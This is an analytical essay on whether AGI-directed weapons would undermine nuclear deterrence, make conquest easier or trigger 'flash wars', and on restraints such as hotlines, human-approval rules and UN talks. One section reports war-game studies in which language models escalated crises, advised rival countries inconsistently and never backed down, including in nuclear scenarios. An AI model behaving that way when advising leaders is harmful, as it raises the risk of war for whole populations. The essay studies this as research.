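Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives, and it might destroy a city. Missile defences could stop some of the missiles fired by surviving launchers, but no government could be sure of that. The 18% figure assumes that the chances are independent, and they may not be. A new sensor might reveal every launcher of one type, and a single software error might cause the attacker to miss them all.

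Submarines rely much less on numbers. Britain and France usually each have only one or two missile submarines at sea, so their deterrents depend on those being extremely hard to find. Researchers are trying to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance a submarine causes and combine it with other signals. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. At the time of their paper, nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough.

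Distance is a major obstacle to detecting submarines magnetically. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector would have to be 1,000 times as sensitive to pick it up from 10 km away as from 1 km. A country would need about 32,000 detectors with a range of 10 km to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Canada. A country that makes millions of drones might be able to make that many, but the detectors would have to work for months at sea and distinguish submarines from natural variations in the Earth's magnetic field.

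They would also have to report what they found. Shashank Joshi pointed out on ChinaTalk that radio waves hardly penetrate water and that sending messages by sound is clumsy. Horowitz suggested that AGI might be used to work on this problem. An attacker wouldn't have to search the whole ocean if it could follow each submarine from its port, which navies have tried to do for decades.

Mobile missiles on land are probably easier to find. A launcher that drives at 50 km/h for half an hour after a satellite passes could be anywhere within 25 km, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If satellites or drones pass every three minutes, the distance shrinks to 2.5 km and the area to about 20 square kilometres. AI could examine the images far faster than people can. But launchers can wait in tunnels, and decoys can drive around outside.

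American and allied aircraft searched for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks in 1991, but a later US Air Force study couldn't confirm that they had destroyed any. Satellites, drones and software have improved enormously since then, so the result is a weak guide to what an AGI could do, but it shows that a search can fail badly even when the attacker controls the sky.

Fearon's point about testing is strong, because nobody can rehearse a full attack on another country's nuclear forces. But a navy could test the hardest part, finding submarines, by secretly tracking them for years in peacetime.

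A reliable disarming strike therefore looks very unlikely after a lead of a few months, since the attacker would have to build and place all those sensors. A decade of much faster research is a more serious threat to submarines, though their owners would also have years to respond. (A government might still fear a sudden breakthrough, whether or not one was possible.)

Even if nuclear weapons stay hidden, they protect only some countries. Most countries have none, and Weisiger accepts that nuclear powers also compete over interests they wouldn't risk nuclear war over. A large lead in AGI could decide a war against a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

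### From victory to political control

Finally, Weisiger argues that winning battles doesn't guarantee control of a country. The United States quickly defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but it couldn't impose the political systems it wanted, despite its superior firepower. An AGI could produce persuasive propaganda, but people who suspected a message came from the enemy's AI might resist even harder.

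This argument assumes that controlling a population takes many people. By an old rule of thumb, an occupier facing resistance needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, so a country of 40 million would require 800,000, more than most armies have. AGI could change this if robots did most of the patrolling and software tracked everyone's movements and messages. Several of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried about governments using AI for surveillance and to suppress dissent. An occupier that lost robots instead of soldiers would also face less pressure at home to leave.

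Some occupiers have succeeded without any of this technology. The Allies remade the governments of West Germany and Japan after 1945, helped by their complete victory and large amounts of aid. The failures in Afghanistan and Iraq are therefore good evidence that military superiority isn't enough for political control, but not that occupiers can never achieve it.

Many wars have smaller aims. A country that wants to sink a rival's fleet, destroy its weapons factories or seize an uninhabited island doesn't need to govern anyone. For those purposes, an AGI that could only win battles might be enough.

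## Would these weapons make wars more likely or harder to stop?

Weapons directed by AGI could affect how readily governments go to war, even if neither side had a lead in AGI. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s over whether war is more likely when attack is easy. Autonomous weapons add the worry that machines might escalate a fight before anyone could intervene.

### The security dilemma

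In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how countries that all want peace can still end up arming against one another. Much of what a country does to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary warned the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain.

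The dilemma is worse when attack is easy, because a country then risks more by waiting to see what its neighbour intends. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain could take a relaxed view of quarrels in Europe because it was an island. Austria, which had strong powers all around it, claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was also worse when countries couldn't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A concrete shelter threatens nobody, but a country that buys 100,000 drones to stop an invasion could use many of them to start one. Its neighbour can't tell from satellite pictures what software the drones run, and an update could change it overnight. Short-range interceptor drones are less alarming, though an invading army could bring them along.

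Planners can also overlook the peaceful option. In 1903 a British officer compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Afghan border. Jervis points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one.

### Does easy conquest cause wars?

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) gives ten reasons to expect more wars when conquest is easy. The most obvious is that attackers lose less and succeed more often. Out of fear, even a peaceful country may want more territory if its border is hard to defend, and it will fiercely resist small gains by a rival that could use them to make larger ones. Governments also become more secretive, so they misjudge one another's strength.

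Changes in strength also become more dangerous. Suppose a country goes from having twice its neighbour's forces to having half. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage, neither country could conquer the other before or after the change. If 1.5:1 is enough, the country could conquer its neighbour before the change, and the neighbour could conquer it afterwards. A government that sees such a change coming has a reason to attack while it is still ahead. Fear that a rival will soon have AGI could create the same incentive, even if that fear is exaggerated.

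Van Evera uses "offence dominance" loosely, to mean that conquest is easier than usual, and he counts only taking and holding territory as conquest. By his theory, drones that make ground harder to capture should make wars of conquest less likely, even if they also sink ships and burn refineries. But Russia has kept attacking in Ukraine despite tiny advances, so a strong defence doesn't reliably end a war that has already begun.

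James Fearon made nearly the opposite argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper he first presented in 1995. If conquest is easy, a country that loses a war may lose everything, so its leaders should be more careful about starting one. Suppose two equal countries have 100 provinces each. If defence is strong, a war might leave the winner with 105 and the loser with 95, but if attack is easy, the winner might take all 200. With even odds, the average result is 100 provinces in both cases, but a cautious leader would much rather risk five provinces than the whole country.

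Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but says history has very few examples of policymakers who saw easy conquest as a reason for caution. Caution is also less useful against a neighbour who likes taking risks. A leader who expects that neighbour to attack anyway may strike first.

Other scholars doubt that the relationship is so simple. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a mathematical model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is very strong, because a little spending is enough to deter an attack. They do worse when attack is very easy, because war is likely, and worst somewhere in between. If the model is right, AGI could leave countries worse off without making attack dominant. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and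 almost always compete. If so, the United States and China would probably race to build swarms whether or not swarms favoured attack.

### The armies of 1914

Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and those beliefs may be wrong. Van Evera argues that mistakenly believing conquest is easy creates the same dangers as conquest actually being easy, and that such beliefs have had even larger effects than the balance itself.

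The European armies of 1914 are the standard example. Most of their generals expected a short war that the attacker would win, so a few days seemed to matter enormously. On July 31 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that every day's delay in calling up reservists would mean losing 15 to 20 kilometres of territory. Germany's plan required its army to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège almost as soon as it mobilised, which left little time for diplomacy. When the French attacked in August, about 27,000 of their soldiers died in one day, and by the end of the year both sides were in trenches.

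If the generals had understood how strong defence was, their governments could safely have waited. But the offensive plans were partly reasonable. France needed Russia to attack Germany from the east to take pressure off the French army, and Van Evera accepts that defending an ally can require offensive forces. The German army also got close to Paris before the French and British stopped it.

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that easy conquest and large first-strike advantages are now rare, but policymakers often believe in them anyway. Drone footage could encourage this mistake, because armies publish videos of drones hitting their targets and seldom of drones missing them. A government that thought its swarms were unstoppable might start a war it could not win.

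### Striking drones on the ground

Even if defence is strong, both sides may want to strike first. Suppose two countries each keep 1,000 drones on 100 lorries, ten to a lorry. One country sends two drones against each of the other's lorries, and each drone has an independent 50% chance of destroying its target. The attack uses 200 drones and destroys about 75 lorries, along with the 750 drones on them.

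| How the victim keeps its drones | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten on each lorry | 800 | 250 |
| Each in a separate place | 800 | 900 |

(In the second row, each of the 200 attacking drones goes after a different drone.)

If the drones are on lorries, the attacker ends up with a 3.2:1 advantage. If conquest required 5:1, the attacker couldn't take the other country, so the balance would still favour defence. But each government would much rather be left with 800 drones than 250, and each knows the other feels the same. In a crisis, either might attack simply because it expected the other to.

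Spreading drones out removes the incentive to strike first, because the attacker would end up with fewer drones than its victim. Strong shelters can also remove it. Both cost money, and scattered drones need more crews and better communications. Launching the drones as soon as a warning arrives is cheaper, but a false alarm could then put hundreds of armed drones in the air. This would be less dangerous with drones that can land again than with missiles, which nobody can call back.

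Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed how much a surprise attack can destroy when valuable aircraft are parked in the open. AGI could strengthen the incentive to strike first by finding parked drones faster and timing attacks better, but it could also help the drones' owner move them unpredictably.

### Flash war

A war could also start without anyone choosing to strike first. This could happen if two countries had armed drones and ships on either side of a disputed strait, and both had set their software to respond to attacks automatically.

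1. A drone with a navigation fault crosses the middle of the strait.
2. The other side's software classifies it as an attacker, and a ship shoots it down.
3. The first side's software detects the loss and fires at the ship.
4. The second side's drones attack the radar that guided the shot.
5. Losing a radar looks like the start of a major attack, so the first side's software launches every drone that might otherwise be destroyed on the ground.

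Each rule might seem reasonable by itself, and the early steps could take less than a minute. Scharre has called this a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading was busier, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This made trading busier, so the first program sold even faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, to its lowest point of the day, and more than half of that fall happened within minutes. Then an automatic rule stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and share prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000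 trades made at absurd prices.

Runaway escalation between autonomous weapons would be harder to stop than a stock market crash driven by trading algorithms. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can halt both sides in a war at once or undo a missile strike. Falling prices also attract buyers, which helps to end a crash, whereas mounting losses often make an enemy fight harder. Engineers would have trouble preventing such escalation in advance, because each side keeps its software secret and nobody can test how the two systems will react to each other.

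War is slower than a market in one respect, because weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 185 km/h would need about 16 minutes to cross a strait 50 km wide, so after the first exchange of fire, the two governments might have time to talk before a large attack arrived. Cyberattacks leave less time. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from a group of American and Chinese security experts that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

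### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders might use those minutes to ask a language model for advice, so researchers have tested how these models behave in a crisis. The first studies, from 2024, used models that are now obsolete. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model run eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tried tended to escalate. In another, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices.

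In 2025 Jensen and other researchers at CSIS and Scale AI tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Two governments in the same position could therefore get quite different advice, depending on which model each used and which country it was advising.

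*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing countries in a nuclear crisis. The widespread human reluctance to use nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides' threats were credible, the conflict sped up, the opposite of what deterrence is supposed to achieve. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure.

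People also take risks in war games that they would avoid in a real crisis, so this is weak evidence that such a model would start a nuclear war. It is better evidence that a government shouldn't count on its model to suggest backing down. Newer models may behave differently, and training could probably make them more cautious. Researchers are also widening the tests, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

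### Wars with fewer soldiers at risk

A government that sends machines instead of soldiers will probably face less opposition at home, which makes it easier to start a war. Using machines may also make some incidents less serious. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought was disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died.

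In war games with military officers, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, but retaliated less when the enemy shot a drone down. Drones may therefore lead to more small confrontations without necessarily causing more wars. Such restraint would be less likely if an autonomous swarm killed people, because their government would have deaths to avenge even if the attacker lost only machines.

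The fear of casualties also restrains some governments much less than others. If Ukraine's estimates are even half right, Russia has accepted tens of thousands of dead and seriously wounded soldiers a month. Having autonomous weapons might therefore have made little difference to its leaders' decision to invade.

Robots could have a larger effect on how long such a war lasts. Armies often stop fighting because they run out of soldiers, or because the public turns against the losses. A country that lost mainly robots could keep fighting as long as it had the factories and money to replace them. Its enemy would have a strong reason to attack the factories, so civilians might be in more danger even as fewer soldiers died. That danger could also discourage leaders from starting the war.

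### Could restraints work?

The simplest proposal is that a person must approve every attack. In the strait example, an officer might have recognised that the stray drone was lost. People have prevented disasters this way, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

The main argument against requiring human approval is speed. A ship under missile attack can't wait for an officer, so any practical rule would have to exempt some defences. Armies also fear losing to an enemy that drops the rule. Outside inspectors would find it very hard to check compliance, since the same drone can operate with or without human approval. And an officer who has to approve 100 targets in a few minutes may barely check them.

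Governments could instead limit where and for how long a weapon may choose targets. If the drones in the strait had been allowed to attack only within 5 km of their own ships, the fighting would probably not have reached the radar on shore. But jamming can make a drone lose track of its position, and an enemy that discovered the boundary could wait just outside it. The other side also can't see a limit set in software, so a physical limit is easier to check. A drone that flies at 60 km/h on a battery that lasts 20 minutes can't travel more than 20 km, whatever its software. Armies may reject such a limit because it would rule out many useful missions.

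The two sides could also agree to pause automatic attacks after an incident, as the futures exchange paused trading in 2010. Even ten minutes would give people time to find out what had happened. But a side that was winning would not want to stop, and either side could use the pause to reload or move its forces. Jamming might also keep some weapons from receiving the order to pause, and if one of them fired, it would look like cheating.

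Hotlines are the easiest measure to agree on because they don't limit anyone's weapons. After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also promised to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

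Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that military officials from the two countries discussed crisis communication again on November 2–3. But the Russian magazine *Profil*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the US and China were still negotiating the memorandum in mid-November and that disagreements within the US administration were slowing it down.

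A hotline works only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the new channels to the voluntary measures that helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid misunderstandings. She stresses that the channels are not arms control, since they include no enforcement or verification and don't change the balance of AI power.

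Countries may find stronger agreements hardest to reach when they need them most. According to Van Evera, governments break agreements more readily when conquest is easy, because they gain more by cheating. They therefore demand closer inspection at the same time as they become more secretive.

### Promises and rules in late 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

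*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that no joint text records the agreement and that neither government has explained how it would work. Describing the agreement, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", which taken literally would rule out the automatic guns that navies have used for decades. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, which would permit those guns but also the first few shots over the strait. In 2024 the two countries agreed more narrowly that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

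Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN-backed talks in Geneva ended with a pledge to hold further discussions, aimed at developing new rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The pledge does not settle whether they will be, and a proposal by seven countries to start negotiating a rulebook failed. The talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

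Supporters of binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might keep them out of many smaller armies, but it would do little to prevent a flash war between the largest ones.
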